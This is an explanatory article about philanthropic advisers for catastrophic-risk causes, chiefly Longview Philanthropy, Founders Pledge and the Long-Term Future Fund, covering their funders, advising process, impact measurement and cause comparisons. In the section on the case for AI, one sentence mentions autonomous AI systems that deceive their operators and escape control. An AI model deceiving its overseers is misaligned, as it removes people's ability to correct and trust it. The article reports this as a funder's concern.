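# Longview Philanthropy and donor advising for longtermist and catastrophic-risk causes

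## Who funds work on far-future and catastrophic risks, and who advises them

Donor advising for catastrophic risks is a small branch of philanthropy. Advisers help wealthy people fund work that might prevent global disasters, such as a war between nuclear powers, an engineered pandemic or the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They find donors, brief them on the risks and recommend projects. Often they also take the money into their own funds and choose the grants themselves. Longview Philanthropy does this for very rich individuals. Founders Pledge recruits entrepreneurs, for these causes and many others. The Long-Term Future Fund accepts gifts of any size and makes mostly small grants.

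All three have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also has close ties to the movement. It is a San Francisco grantmaker, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, that mostly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

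### The ideas and the vocabulary

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, and John and MacAskill (2020), in *Longtermist institutional reform*, expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. A donor who accepts this estimate and gives future people the same weight as present ones should pay a great deal to slightly reduce the chance that humanity dies out. One such donor is Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In 2019 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and wrote in his pledge letter, *Ben Delo*, that he meant to protect the long-term prospects of humanity (Delo 2019).

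A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of the world's people would qualify, even if humanity later recovered in full. Donors don't have to be longtermists to worry about such a virus, since it would kill people alive today, and Longview's public language has shifted towards this broader concern. In 2021, the *Longview Philanthropy* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, described a "longtermist grantmaking organization" with three interests: reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin), institutions for future generations, and research into global priorities. Longview now speaks of reducing the risk of a major global catastrophe and of challenges "in the decades ahead", with effects that last for centuries. New donors can agree with this description while accepting fewer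 philosophical claims.

A *major donor* is someone who gives over $1 million a year, the level at which Longview offers its full service of education, grant recommendations and reports on results. A *pooled fund* combines many donors' money and lets appointed managers choose the grants. A *public fund* accepts gifts from anyone and publishes its grants, as Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund did. A *private fund* admits large donors and reports only to them. Longview's private funds offer what a later version of the EA Forum entry calls "enhanced reporting and confidential insights". *Should you donate through funds?* (suryanshm, aog and Sim, 2025), written for Longview, argues that there is a strong case for most people to give through funds like these instead of picking organisations themselves, though Longview runs such funds and has an interest in that conclusion.

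A *donor-advised fund* is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants from it later. An entrepreneur whose shares rise sharply in December can move some into the account before the year ends, take the deduction, and spend the next five years deciding which charities to recommend.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a gift makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a foundation was about to pay a laboratory's whole budget of $500,000, a donor who pays it first changes almost nothing at the laboratory, but frees the foundation's $500,000 for something else. *Fungibility* is the extent to which a gift frees another funder's money in this way. In the discussion under *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, a representative of one global health fund explained that if it ran short of money for a promising project,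 it would expect to ask Open Philanthropy or another donor to pay. A gift to that fund may therefore save Open Philanthropy an expense. The problem is greater in a field with one very large funder, because that funder is so often the one that would have paid otherwise.

### Why a donor would want an adviser

Most rich people who want to give money away can find plenty of help, and universities, hospitals and museums have whole departments that ask for it. Far-future causes had nothing like this for a long time, and few foundations had staff who knew the subject. Gunther (2019) observed in *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist who’s trying to stop humanity from* that, with few exceptions, charitable giving "seeks to address today's problems". Tuna told Forbes India that a donor with billions to give away over decades and no fixed cause had nowhere to go. She left journalism in 2011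 to work on the couple's philanthropy and spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She ignored that advice and looked for a way to compare causes, settling on three tests: how many people a problem affects, how many others already work on it, and whether philanthropy can make real progress. Few donors can spend a year on interviews or build a research staff afterwards, as she did.

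Charities find it harder than businesses to judge their results because they have no sales to show whether people value what they provide. In global health, funders can at least count outputs, such as how many children took pills. Coefficient's staff also convert many of their health grants into years of healthy life, and Forbes India reports that each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. These estimates may be rough.

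Nobody can count the deaths that pandemic prevention averts. Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people by one in a million. On average it saves 100 lives at $10,000 each, which is a very good bargain. If the true reduction is one in 100 million, the project saves one life on average for the full $1 million. The donor would never learn which estimate was right, because the world would look the same in both cases. Inside Philanthropy's *A Young Cryptocurrency Billionaire Turns to Philanthropy, Zeroing in on Catastrophic Threats* gives the longtermist argument that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe counts for a lot, because the benefit reaches every later generation. That argument greatly raises the stakes but does not make the small chance easier to estimate.

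Donors have to rely on advisers' judgement, but donors can't easily tell good judgement from bad, and advisers get little feedback on whether theirs is good.

The small number of donors also affects how advisers work, since persuading one can bring in enough to cover many years of an adviser's salary. The University of Oxford's *Changing how and what people give to effective altruistic causes* reproduces a statement in which Effective Giving UK, the advisory group that was Delo's first contact with effective altruism, valued his pledge at over $500 million. The figure was what he promised to give over his lifetime, but it explains why an adviser would court one person for months without charge.

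Longview's services are free, so outside funders cover its costs. The EA Forum entry lists Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first among them, followed by private backers such as Martin Crowley and Justin Rockefeller. Open Philanthropy lists one general support grant of $15.96 million in October 2024 and another of $4.02 million, which are large sums for an organisation of Longview's size. This funding matters to donors who want advice independent of Coefficient. Longview states that donors cannot direct or approve its grant evaluations or its choice of focus areas, but this policy doesn't remove its financial dependence.

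### The three organisations

Natalie Cargill, a London barrister who had also worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council, founded Longview in 2018 as Effective Giving UK, the group that advised Delo. Open Philanthropy confirms the name change in a note to its account of working with Delo. The name seems to have changed between 2020, the date of a letter from Effective Giving that Oxford cites, and May 2021, when the EA Forum's entry already used the new one.

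Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity that housed several effective altruist projects, once gave Longview operational support, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcement renaming of legal entity to Effective Ventures Foundation*. Longview now has its own legal entities in Britain and the United States; the American one is a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity. Simran Dhaliwal, co-chief executive at the time of the Giving What We Can interview *Simran Dhaliwal* (2022), is now sole chief executive. Katie Hearsum is president, a title Cargill once held, and Longview lists Cargill only as its founder. In late 2026 Longview listed ten people on its AI grantmaking team and four on nuclear weapons. It also counts biological threats among its concerns but lists no separate programme for them.

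The Long-Term Future Fund is a year older and has never been a separate charity. It is one of several pooled funds on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, launched in February 2017. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the Centre, advised on setting up the fund. EA Funds left the Centre in 2020, though it said both remained part of Effective Ventures. The two were merging again, according to a notice of 30 April 2025 linked under *Introducing the EA Funds*.

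The fund's leadership has changed several times. Nick Beckstead, who also made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone until July 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds an update from CEA* says he left because the job should go to people who had more time for it and could not make most of their grants through other means. In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism handed the fund to a team led by Matt Fallshaw, a co-founder of the accessories company Bellroy, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. One commenter immediately objected, arguing that enthusiasts without a research record should not judge AI research, since nobody would let them judge a proposal for a new vaccine. Fallshaw answered that he had chosen the team partly for its knowledge and connections, and that it would consult outside experts where its own knowledge fell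 short. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves the team to decide when it needs outside help. Asya Bergal later took the chair, and in 2023 EA Funds announced that she planned to step down.

Founders Pledge, which David Goldberg co-founded in London in 2015, reaches donors earlier, before they sell their companies. Its members, mostly technology entrepreneurs, pledge a share of what they make from the sale, and its staff then advise them on where to give. It consists of a British charity, an American 501(c)(3) and a German non-profit company, according to *Luke Ding*, its profile of one of its trustees.

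Ding has ties to several organisations in this small field. A former partner at the fund manager Brevan Howard, he gave early funding that helped Founders Pledge and the Centre for Effective Altruism grow. In 2018 he became chair of a sister fund to the Long-Term Future Fund, and he now sits on Longview's advisory board. Cargill joined the team of EA Funds' animal welfare fund, also in 2018. Such overlaps are natural in a young field and make it easy to share information, but a donor who consults two of these organisations may not get fully independent opinions.

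### Where the money comes from

According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $4 billion, including more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. About $21 billion remains, not counting their donor-advised funds. Roughly half of that belongs to Moskovitz and half is in their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs and Alexander Berger runs, recommends almost all of their grants.

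These totals cover every cause, and the largest share has gone to global health, including $308 million to the Malaria Consortium. Spending on AI safety is much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, a page on an unofficial reference site that uses machine-written summaries, estimates it at about $50 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the couple's total giving in 2025. The same site estimates that Coefficient supplies about 60% of external funding for AI safety. Neither figure is reliable enough to depend on, but together they suggest that a small part of one funder's budget provides most of the field's external funding.

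Coefficient has recently tried to attract and manage other donors' money too. Donors including Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, committed more than $200 million to its initiatives in 2025. They helped start two large funds, one to reduce lead poisoning and the other to promote economic growth and abundance, so their commitments are little evidence of whether new billionaires want to fund work on catastrophic risks.

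Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other notable long-standing individual funder. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grant rounds have totaled tens of millions of dollars a year.

The FTX Future Fund was a third funder for a few months in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed the fund, which announced in February that it hoped to give at least $100 million that year. FTX had collapsed by November. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, Longview had received $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy made a single grant to Longview of slightly more than $15 million.

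Giving by other donors is harder to total. The Long-Term Future Fund raised a little over $4.8 million between March 2017 and November 2020, about as much as Tuna and Moskovitz gave every three days in fiscal 2025. Longview's donors account for more money. According to Longterm Wiki, Longview has directed more than $140 million since 2018, including over $89 million towards AI risk, though the site grades its own article at 45 for quality. Some of the money is counted twice because Coefficient also gives to the smaller funds. In 2023, for instance, it offered the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 given by others, up to $3.5 million.

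## Recruiting and advising a wealthy donor

Longview looks for major donors through people who already know them. In April 2025, while announcing a new service, it asked readers for introductions to people rich enough to sign the Giving Pledge, and promised to follow the introducer's wishes about how to approach them. According to the EA Forum entry, interested donors should write to Simran Dhaliwal, who runs the organisation.

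### From first meeting to grant report

Longview often has to teach new donors about AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons policy before they can judge a grant. Its staff give briefings, introduce donors to outside experts and arrange longer courses led by experts.

Advice at this stage can determine which causes a donor cares about. Karnofsky (2019) reports in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, a post for Open Philanthropy, that Longview helped Delo identify the long-term future as his top priority. That choice of cause probably matters more than any single grant, and his advisers were not neutral about it. Longview has made some grants in global health and animal welfare, but the briefings it offers on its *About* page are on "the risks we work on", so a donor who wants an equally thorough case for malaria or education will need to look elsewhere.

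Longview runs social events alongside its teaching. Longterm Wiki's copy of Longview's events page lists events from 2019 to 2025, ranging from dinners to residential retreats and including a summit on nuclear weapons philanthropy. Longview invites the guests itself, and mixes donors with academics, policy makers and people from industry. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $60,000 for an event on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that may disinfect the air in occupied rooms, and $165,000 for another in 2023.

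A rich person has good reason to be wary of anyone who wants them to give money away, but less reason to be wary of someone who has just given away their own. Meeting other donors can therefore probably reassure them in a way that a briefing can't. Longview also introduces clients to other groups of philanthropists. Three donors it connected with the Giving Pledge went on to sign, though some of them might have signed without the introduction. Taryn Jensen, a relationship lead at the Giving Pledge, sits on Longview's advisory board.

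The next step is a giving plan, for which Longview offers "tailored strategic planning". In practice, the donor has to decide how much to give each year, how to divide it between causes, and whether to give directly to organisations or through one of Longview's funds. Many donors will presumably revise the plan as they learn more.

Longview then recommends particular grants. Its staff investigate each one in two stages, and at least two staff members must regard it as exceptional, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. The donor receives a written report with a short summary, the main premises and evidence, and an explanation of how the project is supposed to work. The report must also include the best case against the grant, numerical predictions about its results, and a plan for monitoring it.

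The predictions are the most useful part for a donor who has no other way to judge the adviser. Suppose the adviser gives a 70% chance that a research group will hire three specialists and publish a test for dangerous AI behaviour within 18 months. The donor can check whether this happens, and after 30 such predictions will have a fair idea of whether events the adviser gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The donor still won't know whether the test made a catastrophe less likely, but an adviser who is regularly wrong about hiring is unlikely to be right about catastrophes.

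Once the donor agrees, Longview checks that the organisation is registered with the relevant regulator, looks at how it is governed, and asks about any big changes ahead. Payment can come from the donor's foundation, a donor-advised fund or one of Longview's own funds. The recipient signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions. Longview's staff then check in regularly, asking how the grant has performed against expectations and whether they would make it again. They investigate again before any renewal. Because Longview both recommends the grant and assesses the result, a donor who has doubts should ask to see the original predictions next to the final report.

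In late 2026 Longview Philanthropy listed nine staff on its advisory team and fourteen on its two grantmaking teams. Three of the advisory staff are development officers, whose jobs resemble those in a university fundraising office. One of them manages a "segment" of the donor portfolio and runs systems that keep donor engagement "on track".

### A cheaper service for donors who are already convinced

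Until 2025 Longview offered no smaller version of its full service, so a donor with $300,000 a year for AI safety could give to a public fund or find projects alone. In April 2025 Longview began advising people who wanted to give more than $100,000 a year to AI projects and already understood the case for doing so.

These donors get an introductory call with Dhaliwal or one of the AI grantmakers, who match them with grants that suit their interests, industry and location. They can see Longview's top AI recommendations and give to its private Frontier AI Fund. There may also be a group dinner or presentation. Longview had already tried this with finance professionals in December 2024 and with employees of a technology company in February 2025, and thought both had gone very well.

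The second condition, that donors must already be convinced, follows from the cost of teaching them. Suppose that briefings, retreats and private meetings cost $50,000 in staff time for each new donor. That is 5% of the first year's giving for someone who gives $1 million, and 50% for someone who gives $100,000. The larger donor may also later give far more. Longview can therefore afford to spend a year teaching a sceptical billionaire, but not a sceptical smaller donor.

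Longview Philanthropy argues that smaller donors can fill gaps the largest funders leave, and that a gift which does so can be worth several times as much as the same sum from an existing donor. Some projects need money that the largest donors are unlikely to provide in full. Others can take money only from certain kinds of donors, or would benefit from having more than one backer. A British policy institute, for instance, might want British donors so that officials don't think it speaks for a Californian foundation. The argument is plausible for such cases, but "several times" is Longview's own estimate, and Longview has an interest in telling new donors that their money is unusually valuable.

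### Promising first and taking advice later

Founders Pledge works in the opposite order, asking for a promise first and giving most of its advice once a member has something to give. According to *Take the Founders Pledge*, the promise covers a sale and other events that turn a founder's shares into cash. CharityJob's recruitment profile, *Founders Pledge*, describes the promise as a legal commitment.

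Joining Founders Pledge is free. Signing takes two minutes, according to its article *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge*, and members may give to any charity they like, with as much advice as they want. They don't have to accept an argument about future generations, which greatly helps in recruiting thousands of people. One member, the software founder Henry Stanley, also values being among others who have promised a large share of the proceeds from a sale, because it changed his idea of what was normal.

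Founders make the pledge before they have a fortune, when promising 10% of it is fairly easy, and by the time the money arrives they will have made the decision years earlier. A weakness of this approach is that many of them may never need an adviser. Founders Pledge advised 254 members and their families in 2025, and its membership had passed 2,300 by late 2026. The members it didn't advise may have had nothing to give yet, or may not have wanted help.

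The advice to donors can be detailed. Gal Podjarny, who pledged with her husband, recalls staff asking about their theory of change (the steps by which they expected their gifts to produce results) and how involved they wanted to be. The couple decided they wanted to work closely with projects and set up their own foundation.

By late 2026, Founders Pledge members had pledged over $13.6 billion. About 14% of that, $1.9 billion, had reached what the organization's *Support our mission* calls "high-impact charities and causes". Members owe a share of their proceeds only once they receive them, so the gap doesn't mean they are breaking their pledges. Proceeds may take ten years to arrive, and many start-ups fail before then, in which case the founder owes nothing.

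Paper valuations widen the gap. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, has pledged all his personal gains from his AI company, Ineffable, which investors valued at $5.1 billion. The Deep Dive reports that Founders Pledge called this the largest commitment in its history. The company had no product or revenue at the time, so nobody can say how much money the pledge will produce. In April 2026 Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* gave the pledged total as $11.5 billion. The total rose by about $2 billion in the next seven months, more than the $1.5 billion members pledged in all of 2025. One or two commitments on this scale could account for most of that rise.

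In 2025 Founders Pledge members contributed $359 million, but only $297 million went out in grants. Members can leave the rest in a donor-advised fund, and during the year Founders Pledge added investment options so that these balances could grow while members decided.

Most of the money also went to charities that the researchers had not recommended. Founders Pledge's *Funding high-impact global change* (2026) put all grants to its recommended charities at $493 million as of March 2026, including gifts from the general public, while members alone had moved more than $1.7 billion to charity. At most 29% of the members' money had therefore followed the recommendations. The share was a little over half in 2025 alone, so the advice seems to be gaining influence. The recommendations cover deworming and infant vaccination as well as nuclear war, so the $493 million does not measure spending on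 catastrophic risks.

### Who pays for free advice

A commercial adviser that charges a percentage of the assets it manages loses income whenever a client gives money away. Free advice avoids that conflict of interest. Founders Pledge says that not charging fees allows it to be "an objective thought partner". But a free adviser still needs funders to pay its staff, and it has to satisfy them as well as its clients.

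Founders Pledge spent $11.6 million on its operations in 2025, subject to final audit. Its *Unlocking extraordinary impact* lists dozens of members who help cover the cost, including Jaan Tallinn and Luke Ding, as well as companies and foundations such as Coefficient Giving. According to Longterm Wiki's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)*, Coefficient Giving granted $4 million over two years, which would cover about a sixth of the annual budget if paid evenly.

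Longview depends on Coefficient for much larger sums. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy's database listed ten grants to Longview, worth $22.25 million in all. Two entries for general support make up 90% of that:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, October 2024 | $15,961,273 |
| General support, December 2023 (four grants) | $4,020,258 |
| AI policy development at the OECD | $770,076 |
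| Free research and education on giving (two grants) | $595,426 |
| Nuclear security grantmaking, April 2022 | $500,000 |
| Two events on far-UVC | $225,000 |
| Support for two researchers | $122,057 |
| Early work on a film project | $57,500 |

The largest grant was originally $15,162,840, according to Open Philanthropy's page for it, and later grew by about $800,000. The general support paid for operating costs. The nuclear grant supported two years of work by Carl Robichaud, who now directs Longview's nuclear programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. The database showed no general support after October 2024.

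Private donors also fund Longview. Besides Martin Crowley and Justin Rockefeller, the EA Forum entry names Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah and Rafael Albert, but gives no amounts. These gifts go to Longview itself and do not show which of its recommended projects, if any, the donors support.

Delo's case is a useful test of whether Coefficient's money compromises Longview's advice, because his advisers did steer him towards Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky credits Longview with initiating a partnership in which Delo would initially give Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year to spend on its longtermist grants. The plan collapsed after Delo faced legal charges. Open Philanthropy never received any of his money, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid in full for the few grants he was supposed to help fund.

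The plan dates from 2019, and the first Open Philanthropy grant to Longview in the database is the nuclear one of April 2022. On this record, Longview recommended Open Philanthropy's judgement before it received Open Philanthropy's money, so the recommendation was probably not made in return for funding. More likely, the two organisations already agreed about what mattered. A donor who wants an independent opinion still has reason for concern, because Longview's rule that funders may not direct its evaluations does not stop its staff from sharing a funder's views.

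Longview could still have a conflict of interest, since it has a reason to please Coefficient, its largest known backer, and a client's gift can save Coefficient money. But it tells its smaller donors to look for projects that big funders leave underfunded, as an adviser should if it wants to add something. In *Evaluation report*, a review for Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) found references to cases where Longview and another funder had shared their reasoning and agreed how much each would pay, though he had not checked detailed examples. Such coordination prevents waste, but it also means that a second funder's approval may not be independent of the first's.

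A better test would be to count how often Longview has recommended projects that Coefficient had turned down, or advised clients against projects that Coefficient supports. Longview could publish those numbers without naming anyone. There is no sign so far that Coefficient dictates Longview's recommendations, but until the numbers are published, a donor who wants someone to challenge Coefficient's worldview should pay for a review from outside this circle.

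### How much money an adviser adds

Free advice is worth funding only if it brings in more than it costs. The usual measure is "money moved", the total that donors give after advice. This is easy to count, but it can overstate the effect of the advice because some of those donors would have given anyway.

Take an illustrative adviser that costs $5 million a year and moves $50 million. If 40% of the money would not otherwise have gone to such causes, $20 million is additional, or $4 for each dollar of cost. Everything depends on the 40%:

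| Share that is additional | Additional money | Per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $1 |
| 20% | $10 million | $2 |
| 40% | $20 million | $4 |
| 60% | $30 million | $6 |
| 80% | $40 million | $8 |

At 10% the adviser has made no net financial gain, since its backers could have given the same $5 million directly to the projects. At 40% the net gain is $15 million. This assumes that the clients' grants are as good as those the backers would have made. If they are only half as good, the $4 in grants gained per dollar spent at 40% is worth $2.

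The sum also treats Longview's two kinds of client very differently. If a billionaire who had planned to build a concert hall funds pandemic prevention instead, almost all of that money counts as additional. If a donor had already decided to give $200,000 to AI safety, none of it counts, however much Longview's advice helps. Yet finding that donor projects 50% better than the ones they would have chosen does as much good as an extra $100,000. Longview tries to allow for this, and its mission statement, reproduced in Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, refers to moving "impact-adjusted money". The idea is sensible, but it requires the adviser to make two uncertain estimates instead of one.

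An adviser that wanted to overstate its effect on giving could do so in several ways. It could count promises as gifts, even those that produced nothing, like Delo's to Open Philanthropy. It could claim every later gift by anyone who once came to a dinner, or count money both when it enters a donor-advised fund and when it leaves. It could also ask happy clients at the end of a retreat how much they would have given without its help, when few would say that the retreat made no difference.

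Founders Pledge's return per dollar spent in 2025 depends heavily on the choice of numerator. It spent $11.6 million and advertises a return of $31.10 per dollar, which matches the $359 million that members contributed. Using the $297 million granted out would give about $26, and using the $1.5 billion of new pledges would give about $129, a figure Founders Pledge doesn't claim. It also reports $16.90 for its recommended charities, which is the most relevant of these figures for someone who trusts its research. None of the figures includes a stated deduction for gifts that members would have made anyway. Multiplying the $16.90 by the illustrative 40% would bring it below $7.

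A seven-to-one return would still be very good, so the case for funding advisers doesn't depend on the largest number. It does require someone to estimate the share honestly, and there is little outside checking. Giving What We Can has evaluated Longview only as a grantmaker, although it says that most of Longview's impact comes from helping major donors.

A simple improvement would be to ask each new donor, before the first briefing, how much they expect to give over the next three years and to what. The adviser could seal the answer and later compare it with what the donor gave. A guess made in advance is much harder to bias in the adviser's favour than one made afterwards, though some donors would guess badly and a few would change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

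### Whether private donors should set these priorities

Some critics object to large-scale philanthropy itself, however efficiently advisers raise the money. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that it lets donors exercise power without answering to an electorate, and that tax deductions make the public pay for part of it. Voters can't remove a donor who neglects hospitals in favour of pandemic forecasting, the way they could remove a minister.

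The public can fund a large share of these donations through lost tax revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that if all the living American billionaires who first signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 met their promise today, charities would receive about $367 billion and the US Treasury could lose as much as $272 billion in tax, or 74 cents for each dollar given. Donors also keep control of much of what they give. Roughly 80% of the estimated $206 billion that the original signatories have donated went into private foundations.

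The objection is especially strong here because so much of the work is meant to influence governments. Donors who pay for AI policy research, unlike those who build museums, hope to change the rules that everyone else will live under. Open Philanthropy granted Longview $770,076 for AI policy at the OECD, a body of mostly rich governments, which put private money close to official decisions. The donors may be right about the policy, but they have more say in it than other citizens.

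Longview's best reply is that democracies neglect future people, who can't vote and whom Longview describes as "systematically disenfranchised". Politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to spend money on a disaster that may be 40 years away, so private donors can pay for what the political system neglects. Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* credits philanthropy with seeding the Green Revolution and driving the campaign against slavery. A list of successes proves little without the failures, but the slavery example is apt because enslaved people couldn't vote either.

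This is a good argument for spending money on behalf of future people, but a weaker one for letting billionaires and their advisers decide how to spend it. Future people can't dismiss these donors and advisers any more than they can dismiss a government, and they can't object when someone claims to speak for them.

Reich himself suggests a more modest defence, that foundations can serve a democracy by paying for long and risky experiments that neither governments nor markets would try, so that the public can later adopt the ones that work. Much of what Longview recommends could qualify, but the public has to be able to see the experiments. Longview's private funds report only to their donors, which Giving What We Can says lets them support confidential or risky projects. Secrecy may be necessary for some work on biological weapons or the theft of AI systems, but it is hard to justify for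 ordinary policy research. Longview would have a stronger answer to Reich if it published its policy research grants after a year or two.

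## Choosing between AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons

Advisers usually compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how few resources it gets and how far extra money can help. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* calls these qualities importance, neglectedness and tractability, and they closely match the tests Tuna settled on after her year of interviews. Longview Philanthropy also looks for problems on which it can make progress quickly.

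The three answers multiply together. Suppose that solving a problem would save 10 million lives, that doubling the money spent on it would solve 2% of it, and that funders now spend $40 million. Another $40 million would then save 200,000 lives, at $200 each. If funders already spent $400 million, doubling that would save the same number of lives at $2,000 each. Low spending is therefore a good sign, but only if other funders have stayed away for bad reasons, and they may have looked closely and found nothing worth funding.

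### Risk estimates and spending

Estimates of the risks vary widely. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has publicly praised Longview, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about two outcomes by 2100. One was human extinction. The other was a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers were:

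| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. They answered in 2022, and their AI estimates are the most likely to be out of date.

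Total spending is also hard to estimate. Longterm Wiki roughly estimates that Coefficient provided $50 million for AI safety in 2024, and that this was about 60% of external funding, which would put the total at about $83 million. Estimates of private spending on nuclear weapons policy range from $32 million to $47 million a year. Any total for biosecurity depends on whether it includes vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which governments pay for anyway.

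On these crude numbers, the choice between AI and nuclear weapons depends on which outcome a donor fears most. Assuming spending of $83 million on AI and $40 million on nuclear weapons, AI ranks ahead by more than two to one when the experts' extinction estimates are divided by spending, but nuclear weapons rank ahead when their catastrophe estimates are used instead. Neither calculation accounts for what AI companies and governments spend, or for how much a grant can achieve.

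### The case for AI

AI has the largest estimated risk and may leave the least time to act. Longview expects AI systems to outperform people at nearly all tasks within the coming decades. It worries about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and about losing control of autonomous systems that can deceive their operators. If such systems might arrive within ten years, a research programme that takes eight years has to start now. A donor who cares about nuclear weapons, by contrast, can expect to face much the same problem in 2040.

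AI could also make the other two risks worse. In a 2024 post on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum, Longview warned that AI could make large biological attacks easier. Its nuclear staff fund research on how AI-enabled targeting affects deterrence. A grant that improves control of AI may therefore reduce all three risks, which grants for vaccines or arms control cannot do to the same extent.

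The case for AI is weakest on tractability. In his review for Giving What We Can, Townsend wrote that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. A fellowship might train someone to find dangerous flaws in AI systems, and that person might then take a job building more powerful ones. AI is also the most crowded of the three causes, but Longview Philanthropy described advocacy on US policy as underfunded in 2025. A donor who can pay for political work may find better opportunities there than in technical research.

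### The case for biosecurity

Of the three, biosecurity has the most concrete defences. Longview believes that thousands of people could already make dangerous pathogens. But an attacker usually needs to obtain genetic material, and the resulting virus has to spread between people, mostly indoors. Donors can fund obstacles to both steps.

The first obstacle is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which compare each order with known dangerous sequences. If an order matches, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. An attacker can try to evade screening by splitting the order between suppliers or finding one that doesn't screen. Donors could pay for free screening software for small suppliers, or for advocacy to make screening compulsory. Advocacy is probably the better investment, since a careless supplier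 has little reason to install even free software.

Better indoor air is the second. Filters remove germs from a room, and far-UVC lamps may kill them. Neither requires anyone to identify the pathogen first, so both could work against ordinary flu as well as a biological weapon. Donors can also measure the results, which is rare in this field. A donor could pay for lamps in 50 care homes, leave another 50 without them, and compare infections over the winter. The trial would show whether the lamps reduce transmission, but it wouldn't prove that they could stop an engineered pandemic.

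Before COVID-19, Longview looked for ways to make vaccines faster, and it later helped pay for a plan to develop far-UVC. The main argument against giving more to this work is that others have good reasons to pay for it. Employers lose money when staff are ill, and governments have recent experience of a pandemic. Philanthropy is most useful for early trials and standards, before anyone can sell the product.

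### Nuclear weapons and MacArthur's exit

Nuclear weapons are a danger that already exists. Longview warns that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people at once and threaten billions more as farming collapsed. The threat to billions depends on disputed models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, but the immediate deaths alone would be a catastrophe. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired, and according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* no successor is under negotiation.

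The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders of nuclear work, left the field as the danger grew. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports $100 million in grants to civil society between 2015 and 2020, on top of $460 million over three decades. The foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* says it decided to stop at the end of 2020 but set aside another $30 million to ease the transition, with the last payments due at the end of 2023.

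In the MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the nuclear staff said they saw no "line of sight" to their goals in the time allowed. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, written by a grantee, gives the main goal as ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating existing stocks by 2025. No foundation could plausibly have done that in ten years with governments opposed. An outside evaluation had criticised this strategy, not nuclear grantmaking in general. MacArthur's exit is therefore poor evidence that money can't help reduce nuclear risk.

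In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur had supplied about $15 million of the $47 million that private funders gave each year. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" as experts left for other fields, but expected Longview's new nuclear programme to give about $10 million a year, reducing the shortfall to about $5 million. But in 2024 Longview said that funding had fallen by half, to under $40 million. That implies an earlier total of up to $80 million, far above Toma's, so the two must be using different baselines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge used a figure of $32 million and noted that the film *Oppenheimer* had cost about three times as much.

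There seems to be more good work than money to fund it. A consortium of funders that Longview helped found received nearly 500 applications in its first round. It considered more than $68 million in proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of that amount. The consortium may have been generous in what it called promising, but even if only a quarter of those proposals deserved support, most of the deserving ones went unfunded.

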